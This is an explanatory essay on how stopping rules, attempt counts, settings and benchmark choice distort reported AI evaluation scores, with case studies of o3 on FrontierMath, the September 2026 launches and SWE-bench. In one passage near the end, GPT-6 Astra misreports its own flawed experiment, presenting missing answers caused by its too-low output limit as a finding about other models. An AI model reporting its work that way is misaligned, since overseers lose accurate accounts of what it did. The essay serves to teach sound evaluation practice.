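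One remedy is to plan the looks at the data and make each test stricter. Gluud and Thorlund describe in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (2025) how McPherson explained this to doctors. Someone who plans ten looks can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring significance at the 1.07% level each time. Medical researchers now do this routinely. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial, for example, planned five looks with such a correction. More flexible versions let researchers change the number and timing of the looks, as long as the results so far don't influence when they look.

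### A bet against the null hypothesis

Anytime-valid tests remove even that restriction. They keep their error rate no matter how often the tester checks the results or why the tester stops. They are easiest to understand as bets.

A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that model A is better than model B, staking a fraction λ of the money on each question. If only A gets the question right, the money grows by a factor of 1 + λ. If only B does, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ. Nothing changes if both are right or both are wrong. After t questions, the gambler's wealth is

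W = (1 + λZ₁)(1 + λZ₂) … (1 + λZₜ)

where Z is 1, −1 or 0 for each question. If A is no better than B, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1.

The tester rejects the null hypothesis when W reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is 20. If the null hypothesis is true, W has some chance q of ever reaching 20, so a gambler who leaves the game on reaching 20 has an expected wealth of at least 20q. But if the gambler cannot go into debt, no rule for leaving a fair game can raise the expected wealth above the starting unit. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. Because q is the chance of *ever* reaching 20, this limit holds no matter when the tester stops. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

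The guarantee makes significance harder to reach. Suppose there are 20 questions that only one of the two models gets right, and A wins 15 of them. In a test planned for 20 such questions, this result is significant, because chance would give A at least 15 wins only about 2% of the time. A gambler who starts with one unit and bets half of the money on A each time ends with 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 13.7 units, which is not enough for significance. One more win would raise the total to 20.5, which is enough.

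### Ranking 395 models

People often look at a leaderboard while testing is still going on, and testers may stop once the order seems clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses bets to limit the risk of wrong conclusions from these early looks. It runs two bets for each pair of models, one in each direction, and averages over several stakes because the best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models. It then considers every possible ordering of the models, including ties. If an ordering is true, certain bets should not make money, so the method eliminates the ordering once the average wealth of those bets reaches 20. It reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on. With at least 95% probability, every statement it makes about the ranks is true at every look.

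In a simulation, six equally accurate models answered 2,000 questions, and the results were checked 200 times. Standard methods made at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used, compared with 1.6% for the new method. With a single planned check, the standard methods erred less than 4% of the time, so the repeated checks caused the problem. Exact ties are a hard case, however, and the standard methods' error rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7% when the models differed by 0.4 points.

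Khosravi and Huo also replayed the results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 50 random question orders. Halfway through MMLU, the method had established which model was better in 86% of the pairs whose final scores differed, and none of these verdicts was wrong. It could identify the top three models with 6.2% of the full evaluation, because it dropped most models early. Among the twenty best models, whose scores were closer, it had settled only half of the pairs halfway through MMLU, and almost none on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

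By the end of MMLU, the method had settled 99.6% of the pairs among all 395 models. This is consistent with Yang and Chen's finding of almost no significant leads between neighbours on the same leaderboard, because most pairs are not neighbours. Khosravi and Huo also defined a model's true rank as its rank on the full benchmark, which is known exactly once every question has an answer. To test whether the same model would lead on new questions, a second version of the method treats the questions as a sample.

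Anytime-valid tests protect only against chance. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, use similar bets to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers to a question. Their method certifies an answer that the model gives more than half the time. If the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, the method will quickly certify it.

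### Whether a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

Some statisticians think that optional stopping needs no correction at all if researchers use Bayesian methods. A Bayesian starts with prior odds, which express how much more probable one hypothesis seems than another before the test, and updates them with the data:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data if H₁ is true) / P(data if H₀ is true)

Suppose a model gets 9 of 12 yes-or-no questions right. The tester may have planned to ask 12 questions, or to stop at the third mistake, which happened to come on question 12. A model that guesses would do at least this well 7.3% of the time under the first plan and 3.3% of the time under the second. So the same answers are significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

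The Bayes factor for a success rate of 75% against guessing is the same under both plans:

0.75⁹ × 0.25³ / 0.5¹² = 4.8

The plan affects how many sequences of answers were possible, but that number multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction, so it cancels out. The statistician Jimmie Savage thought this idea was a scandal when he first heard it in 1952, but *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) recalls that he later wrote, "I can scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right."

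Rouder (2014) checked the idea by simulation in *Optional stopping*. He generated thousands of experiments, some with a real effect and some without, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of, say, 3 to 1 for an effect, about three times as many had a real effect as had none. The stopping rule changed how often particular odds came up but did not make them less accurate.

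de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, replied that this guarantee depends on the prior. Where Rouder's hypothesis allowed a range of effects, he drew the true effect from the same prior that the analysis used. In practice, researchers usually choose a standard prior for convenience, and there is no reason to think that the truth was drawn from it. For a particular true effect, the odds can then be misleading, and the stopping rule affects how misleading they are.

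For example, a tester might compare a success rate of 75% with guessing, which would succeed 50% of the time, when the model's true rate is 60%. As testing continues, the odds in favour of guessing will eventually grow without limit, because results from a 60% rate fit 50% slightly better than they fit 75%. Before then, however, there is a better than even chance that the odds will reach 10 to 1 in favour of 75% at some point. An enthusiast can stop there, while a sceptic can continue until the odds favour guessing. A prior that also allowed for rates near 60% would have prevented this.

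Error rates still depend on the stopping rule, even when the posterior odds do not. If the tester checks the result once, after 12 questions, a guessing model will reach a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the 75% rate 7.3% of the time. If the tester checks after every answer and sets no limit on the number of questions, it will get there between 22% and 33% of the time. A Bayesian may rightly reply that odds of 3 to 1 leave plenty of room for error, but a reader who sees only "the evidence favours reasoning" won't know that.

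The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. When the null hypothesis gives an exact success rate, the Bayes factor behaves like the gambler's wealth, so if the model is guessing, the Bayes factor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *Safe Testing* (2019) shows that for more complicated hypotheses, only some Bayes factors keep their error rate no matter when testing stops. Gandenberger (2017) argues in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* that Bayesians sometimes have to consider stopping rules when making decisions, even if the rules don't change the probabilities.

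### Stopping when the estimate is precise

A tester who only wants to know how often a model succeeds can stop when the estimate is precise enough, whether the score is good or bad. The UK AI Security Institute's program optstop works this way. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains that it regularly calculates an interval that should contain the model's success rate with 97% probability. It stops when

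upper limit − lower limit < δ

where δ is a width that the tester chose beforehand, normally 5 points. The program applies the rule both to single questions, which it may ask several times, and to the whole set. (As a fallback, it can also stop when more answers have almost ceased to narrow the interval.)

With n independent answers, the interval for a success rate p is about 4.34 × √(p(1 − p)/n) wide. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points takes about 1,900 answers if the rate is 50%, and about 680 if it is 10% or 90%. The rule requires the same number of answers for equally extreme low and high scores.

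Stopping on a favourable result biases the score upward. Suppose a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, and the tester stops as soon as right answers outnumber wrong ones. Half the time, this happens on the first question and the score is 100%. With no limit on the number of questions, the reported score averages π/4, or about 79%, although the model's true rate is 50%.

Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level. A full run had about 2,000 answers, ten for each of 200 questions. The program would have cut that number by 57% to 97%, and by 59% to 84% where answers were scored only as right or wrong. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models, but the size of the reduction depends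 mainly on the spread of the scores and the design of the test.

The results after stopping early agreed with those from the full run, which shows that stopping early did little harm, but not that the intervals are accurate. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so the stated 97% is best treated as approximate.

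A narrow interval can be particularly misleading when the success rate is near zero, because a string of failures makes the estimate look precise even if the model occasionally succeeds. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ. Pilditch tested this adjustment on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the program stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With it, the program continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. A model with a 0.65% chance of success on each attempt will fail 120 times in a row 46% of the time, but 910 times in a row only 0.3% of the time. The additional attempts matter most for reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability. None of the nine main tests had a score low enough to trigger the adjustment, so the evidence for it comes from simulations alone.

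### One success in fifty attempts

When successes are rare, the number of attempts can decide whether a model appears able to solve a problem at all. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, fifty give 64%, and two hundred give 98%. With the same model, a tester who stops after ten attempts will usually report a failure, and one who continues until something works will almost always report a success.

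One genuine success establishes the existence claim, however many attempts it took. But a tester who stops at the first success should not estimate the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts, such as 1/5 for a success on the fifth attempt. Over many such tests of a model with a 2% success rate, these estimates would average about 8%, because early successes give estimates far above the true rate.

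The formula applies to one problem at a time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that a benchmark's pass@k is the average of the values for its problems. Two models can therefore both have a pass@1 of 2% but differ at pass@50. A model with a 2% chance on every problem has a pass@50 of 64%, while one that always solves the same 2% of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 2%.

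Current models fall between these extremes. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passes 69% of tasks on a single attempt. If it had a 69% chance on every task, it would pass 99.99% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. It actually passes 87%, so its failures are concentrated on certain tasks. It passes 44% of tasks on all eight attempts.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model passed more tasks at least once than Claude Opus did (19 versus 17), but Claude Opus passed six tasks every time and the Gemini model passed none every time. *Bank-World* also notes that repeated-attempt scores predict success on new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays fixed. If a model can read its earlier failures, or the tester rewrites the prompt between attempts,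 the probability of success changes from one attempt to the next.

A large k also gives bad reasoning more chances to reach a right answer by luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses has a pass@10 of 94%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32 for this reason. The advice makes sense for short answers but much less for computer-checked proofs, because a flawed proof fails no matter how many attempts came before it.

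Someone also has to recognize the successful attempt. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found that a larger budget can make a correct answer more likely to appear among the attempts while making the system's final answer less accurate. Pass@k overstates how useful the model is to a user who cannot check the answers.

### What "solved" should disclose

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open mathematical problems, and people now regularly use AI to try to solve them. A public wiki lists the results, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the wiki doesn't record how many problems people attempted, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

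A success rate can mislead even when the total number of problems is known. Researchers used Google DeepMind's system Aletheia to screen 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and reported results on 13. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were solutions already in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four open problems that Aletheia solved autonomously. Using only those four lowers the rate from 1.9% to 0.6%.

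*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test with a clear stopping rule. The researchers chose 68 open problems in advance, allowed $300 for each, and formally verified every solution. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, at roughly $10,000 per solved problem. The researchers then made extra attempts, in which the model solved two conjectures in only one of three tries. Four of the solutions cost more than $300. Counting these later successes in the original test would have overstated the model's performance under the stated limit.

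Testers also need a rule for runs that end in errors. In those extra attempts, the researchers left out runs that ended because of infrastructure failures. *h1* (2026), a study of an automated theorem prover, counts errors as failures, so its results include sixteen failures on Erdős problem 125, where every attempt timed out. Leaving out such runs gives a better estimate of what the model can do, while including them gives a better estimate of what a user would get. Either choice is acceptable if the researchers report it.

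A report that a model solved a problem should therefore state:

- how many problems the testers tried, and how they chose them
- how many attempts they made at each, including failed and interrupted ones
- the spending limit for each attempt, and whether they raised it after seeing failures
- what they changed between attempts, and what the model could see of earlier ones
- how they picked out the successful attempt and checked it

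### When to stop improving the prompt

A tester who changes the prompt or adds a tool after each failure is doing elicitation, not repeating a test. Suppose one in ten reasonable prompts gets a model to do a task. A critic who stops after three prompts has a 73% chance of finding none that works, and may conclude that the model lacks the ability. A developer who tries up to thirty has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

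Stopping at the first success can also produce a false claim of ability. A model that guesses at 20 yes-or-no questions gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time. A developer who tries up to 50 prompts, stopping at the first to score that well, has a 65% chance of finding one even if the model is guessing every time. This mistake is easy to catch by testing the winning prompt on new questions, where its score will fall to about 50%. When a critic stops too early, after three failed prompts, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone else tries another.

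A critic can also abandon a good prompt because the test prevented it from working. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a search for prompts that would help a model notice omissions in clinical notes. The search allowed too little reasoning for the model to follow some of the instructions. When the researchers reran the winning prompt, unchanged, with a larger reasoning budget, its score rose from 0.546 to 0.669, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.059 to 0.189. Some other prompts gained nothing from extra reasoning. (A search run with the larger budget might have picked a different winner.)

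AI agents now do some of this revising themselves. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments that contained no real effect. The models revised their analyses over ten rounds, seeing the result each time, and reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of cases instead of the expected 5%. The rate fell to 5.4% to 7.9% when they had to finalise each revision before seeing the next batch of data. People who revise prompts can follow the same rule by testing each new version on questions they have not used before.

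### Equal budgets and effort curves

A comparison between two models is fair only if the testers put similar effort into both, with the same number of prompts, similar working time and the same spending limit, all fixed in advance where possible. Testers still have to choose what to equalize. Suppose one model succeeds on 2% of attempts at $1 each, and another on 20% at $20 each. With one attempt each, the second model is ten times as likely to succeed. With a budget of $100 each, the first gets 100 attempts and an 87% chance of at least one success, while the second gets five attempts and a 67% chance. A fair report would give both comparisons.

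Testers also need a rule for attempts that are still running when the budget runs out. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* compares cutting off such attempts with letting them finish. Letting them finish exceeds the stated budget, so two systems with the same nominal limit may use different amounts of compute.

A curve of score against effort tells readers much more than a single score. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares two automatic methods for improving prompts, BudgetAPO and GEPA, at several limits on the number of calls to a model:

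| Calls allowed | BudgetAPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.4 | 66.6 |
| 250 | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| 300 | 71.5 | 66.9 |
| 500 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.9 |

Someone who stopped at 250 calls would report that BudgetAPO leads GEPA by 4.5 points, while someone who stopped at 1,000 would report a tie. Both results are correct for their budgets. The full curve shows that BudgetAPO reaches the tied score in fewer calls and that GEPA catches up.

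Curves also help in judging claims that a model can't do something. If a model's score is still rising when the testers stop, they have not found its limit. A level curve is better evidence of a limit, but the score can still rise later. GEPA's scores barely moved between 100 and 300 calls and then rose by 5 points. Testers who say a model has reached its limit should report how much further they tested after the curve levelled off, and which prompts and tools they tried.

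## Choosing which benchmarks and settings to report

Two developers can each publish a table in which their own model has the best score in every row, just by choosing which benchmarks to include. They can do this even if they plan every run in advance, spend the same amount on each model and report every score accurately.

### Four rows out of twelve

Suppose two equally good models meet on twelve independent benchmarks. There are no ties, and each model has an even chance of leading on each benchmark. The chance that the first model leads on at least four is

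1 − [C(12,0) + C(12,1) + C(12,2) + C(12,3)] / 2¹² = 1 − 299 / 4,096 = 93%

If two models are compared on twelve benchmarks, and each has an independent 50% chance of winning each one, a given model will win at least four about 93% of the time. Its developer can then publish a table of four benchmarks in which the model wins every row. If the developer had named the four benchmarks in advance, the chance of winning all four would have been 1 in 16, or 6%. About 85% of the time, both developers can publish such a table from the same twelve results.

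Selective reporting often works for a worse model too. A model with only a 30% chance of leading on each benchmark has a 51% chance of leading on at least four of the twelve. Leading is harder against several rivals. Against three equally good ones, a model has a 25% chance of leading on each benchmark and a 35% chance of leading on at least four.

Scores on real benchmarks are correlated, since a model that does well on one coding test usually does well on others. In the extreme case where one model leads on every benchmark, the first model would have enough wins to fill its table only half the time.

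Readers can spot some of these tables by checking the error bars. If the models are equally good, each lead is due to luck, and most leads will be too small to be statistically significant. But if one model is better at mathematics and the other at writing code, the leads are real, and a table containing only mathematics benchmarks will pass any significance test while giving a false impression of which model is better overall.

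### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) gave a name to the idea that the choice of tasks can decide the winner in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They averaged the scores of about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests popular at the time. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

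Many of those models were variations on one design, so close scores were to be expected. The choice of four tasks determined which of the leading models came first, but about 49 of the models never came first under any choice.

Those models are long obsolete, but the effect persists in newer ones. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

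Dehghani and colleagues were concerned with how the choice of benchmarks affects whole fields as well as individual results tables. A method that wins on the accepted benchmarks attracts more researchers, who tune it further, so a lead that began by chance can become real. In fields without accepted benchmarks, researchers can pick tests that suit their own method. Dehghani and colleagues call this "rigging the lottery".

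A score averaged over every task in a set still depends on which tasks someone chose to include. Averaging also favours models that do fairly well on everything over a model that is excellent at one thing and poor at another. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), which covers time series classification, openly treats dataset selection as a problem to solve and aims to find a small set that ranks methods in the same order as a larger pool. This guards against a convenient selection from the pool, but the pool itself may still be one-sided.

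### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

A developer who has chosen a benchmark must still decide how to run it. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, later tested the released model, which scored about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch AI's results to April 18, 2025.

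| | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Model | o3 before release | o3 as released |
| Harness and computing | Possibly a stronger harness and more computing | Epoch's own setup |
| Questions | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | A later set of 290 |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

The word "possibly" comes from Epoch's explanation, which BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes. Epoch did not know exactly how OpenAI had run its test. OpenAI replied that the model also differed, as the released o3 was "tuned for speed", Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

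Luck is not a good explanation for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. If OpenAI used the 180 questions, the standard error was about 3.2 points for its score and 1.8 for Epoch's, so the scores were about four standard errors apart.

The change of questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. A score of 25.2% on 180 questions is about 45 correct answers. If the later set had kept all the earlier questions, a model that solved those 45 and nothing else would have scored 15.5%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, the harness or the amount of computing power, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each contributed.

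According to BusinessGhana, the results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%, but most people remembered the 25%. That figure was relevant to the claim that some OpenAI system could solve a quarter of such problems given enough computing, though the 10% would have been more informative for someone deciding whether to use the released model.

In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, lists several other cases in which OpenAI reported higher scores for this family of models than other tests found. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for the smaller o3-mini with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, OpenAI announced 75% for o3 in December, but the best stable result from the released models was 56%, at medium effort.

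The testers could not complete the ARC-AGI run at high effort, so the result is weaker evidence than the failure to replicate that Marcus presents it as. By the time they had spent more than $50,000, fewer than half of the tasks had returned any result. The unfinished run doesn't show that the high setting would have scored either 56% or 75%.

The episode also involved a conflict of interest. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had access to the solutions except those for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

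OpenAI's access to the solutions does not show that it trained o3 on them. If the released model had memorised them, it would probably have scored well above 10%. The holdout set allows a direct check, because a model that relied on the solutions should do worse on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI never received. But a score of 10% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 4 points, so the check could detect a large advantage but not a small one.

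All of these scores are history. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

### The launches of September 2026

Four companies released major models within about a week of one another in September 2026, and each published a table of benchmark results. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows, 27 of which include a score for at least one other company's model. Astra leads in 21 of those 27, ties for first in one and trails in five. One of the five is a general index, on which Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

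The company kept those five rows in the table, so it did not report only its wins. The opening paragraph is more selective, citing 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A sceptic could select in the opposite direction, accurately quoting 37.1% on a genetics benchmark and 40.9% on data science tasks from the same table.

OpenAI labels eight of the rows as internal benchmarks, and Astra comes first in all eight. Outsiders can't check those results or find out how many other internal benchmarks there were. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes the same practice at Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Astra's eight wins are weak evidence of selection, because it also came first in most of the other rows, and in four of the eight it was compared only with its predecessor or with no other model.

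The footnotes to OpenAI's table are unusually informative about settings. They and the row labels supply an example of nearly every choice a tester can make:

| Setting | What OpenAI chose or reported |
|---|---|
| Harness | ARC-AGI-3 ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed |
| Prompt | One coding test included added advice on writing clean code |
| Tools | Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but a screen-reading test without them |
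| Reasoning effort | The best score at any effort level |
| Attempts | On a reverse-engineering test, 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% within four |
| Limits | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a new hacking test with a 300-turn limit, and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |
| Question subset | Only the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, that work offline |
| Metric | Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 |

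Some of these choices greatly affect how large an improvement appears. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new hacking test. Its predecessor scored 5.5% or 11.5%, depending on the turn limit, so the improvement was either sevenfold or a little over threefold. OpenAI printed the 5.5% figure in the table and explained in a footnote that the turn limit had caused the low score.

Reporting a model's best score across effort levels is a reasonable way to show what it can do, but on a small benchmark it can also reward luck. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%, a difference of one or two questions. If two effort levels were equally good and the tester ran each once, taking the higher score would raise the reported score by up to about 0.8 percentage points on average.

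On OSWorld 2.0, which model scores higher depends on the settings. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and says the Claude figure comes from the benchmark's official settings. Anthropic had published 75.4% for Opus 5, using what OpenAI describes as modified tasks and grading. A reader who compared each company's figure for its own model would conclude that Opus 5 scored higher.

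Such mixed comparisons are common. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) traced the sources of that week's tables and found that companies had run their own models but copied many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards and from one another's announcements. A company may therefore compare its own model, run at carefully chosen settings, with a rival's model that someone else ran at lower effort. Copying a score can still be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness.

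Marie's clearest example is AutomationBench, a test of office tasks. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. The companies must have used different test versions, harnesses, limits or scoring rules, because the models had not improved that much between the two announcements. Comparing Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 with Meta's for GPT-5.6 Sol would wrongly put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by about 20 points.

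An outside group can stop developers from choosing favourable settings by testing every model in the same way. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety does this for its dashboard. A uniform setup may still suit some models better than others, so a model's score reflects how well it does in that setup, which can be well below its best.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

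The scoring rule can change how an ability appears to develop, as well as how strong it appears. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in language models, where small models scored no better than chance on a task and larger ones suddenly did much better. Many readers concluded that models could acquire a new kind of reasoning without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the scoring rule often produced the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the grader gives credit only when all ten are right, the score is p¹⁰.

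| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test can miss the early progress. On a test of 100 questions, a model with 50% accuracy per token would have about a 91% chance of getting every question wrong, and a tester could easily report that it has no ability.

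Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic according to how many tokens were wrong, and its improvement with size became smooth. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero scored above chance. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. The researchers also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

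Wei replied that people often want an exact answer. If someone asks for 15 + 23, the answer 37 is wrong, even though it is close. This is a good defence of the scoring rule, but it does not support the claim that something new appeared inside the model at a particular size.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues offered a stronger reply in 2024. They compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. This happened even with scoring rules that gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain those cases.

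Many of the reported jumps therefore came from the metric, but a few tasks seem to have a real threshold. Both sides of the dispute studied models that are now obsolete, but the arithmetic in the table applies to any long task graded only as pass or fail. If testers report partial credit alongside the strict score, readers can see whether a model that scores 0% is nowhere near a solution or is making one mistake in each answer.

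### How SWE-bench Verified went bad

A benchmark that was a sound choice when a developer adopted it may not remain one. SWE-bench takes real bug reports from public software projects, asks a model to fix the bugs, and runs the projects' own tests on the result. Some tasks were faulty, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to report SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when they announced new models.

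OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to two problems, one that made scores too low and one that made them too high.

The first was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes that used any other name.

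OpenAI audited only 138 problems, all of which had given o3 trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so slowing progress on the benchmark was poor evidence that models were reaching a limit.

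The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, trying to get them to reproduce details they could have known only from training. All three did so for some tasks, including the exact code of the original fix. GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them, so a second model checked the most serious cases. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes.

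This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It does not show how many points they gained from it, because OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected.

Retiring a benchmark is also a choice about what to report, and the company that retires it may benefit. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, particularly those of open-model developers. That gives OpenAI a motive to retire the benchmark, but the faults it found are real regardless.

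OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the 731 tasks, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken, and retracted its recommendation. Ganhotra dates the audit to July 2026, five months after the recommendation.

The top score is suspicious. OpenAI's automated review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken. In 4.1% of all tasks, the main fault was that the tests were too lenient, which would help a model pass. If the other 23.3% had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 77%, yet one reached 80.3%. At least some models must therefore have passed tests whose requirements the task did not properly state. They may have guessed the requirements from the surrounding code or memorized them.

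Neither version of SWE-bench appears in the table for GPT-6 Astra. But developers have long known about the problem and have not always dropped the scores. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both attached footnotes about memorisation to coding results they published in 2026. Newer benchmarks are not necessarily better. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

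### Top of the index, short of the standard at work

Even sound benchmarks may leave out much of what people want a model to do. Epoch AI tested this by giving models tasks from its own work, such as planning research, designing graphics and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results against the standard they would apply to a colleague. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

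In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it, so a 65% score did not mean that a model could take over 65% of the work. An earlier round, which included earlier versions of both models, had led to the same conclusion.

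One of the failures involved a flawed test. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other models, but it set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities.

The study has its own selection effects. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Dropping tasks that models can do is sensible if the aim is to track what they still can't do, but it lowers the average. If a model averaged 65% on eleven tasks and would have scored 100% on the one removed, its average on all twelve would have been 68%.

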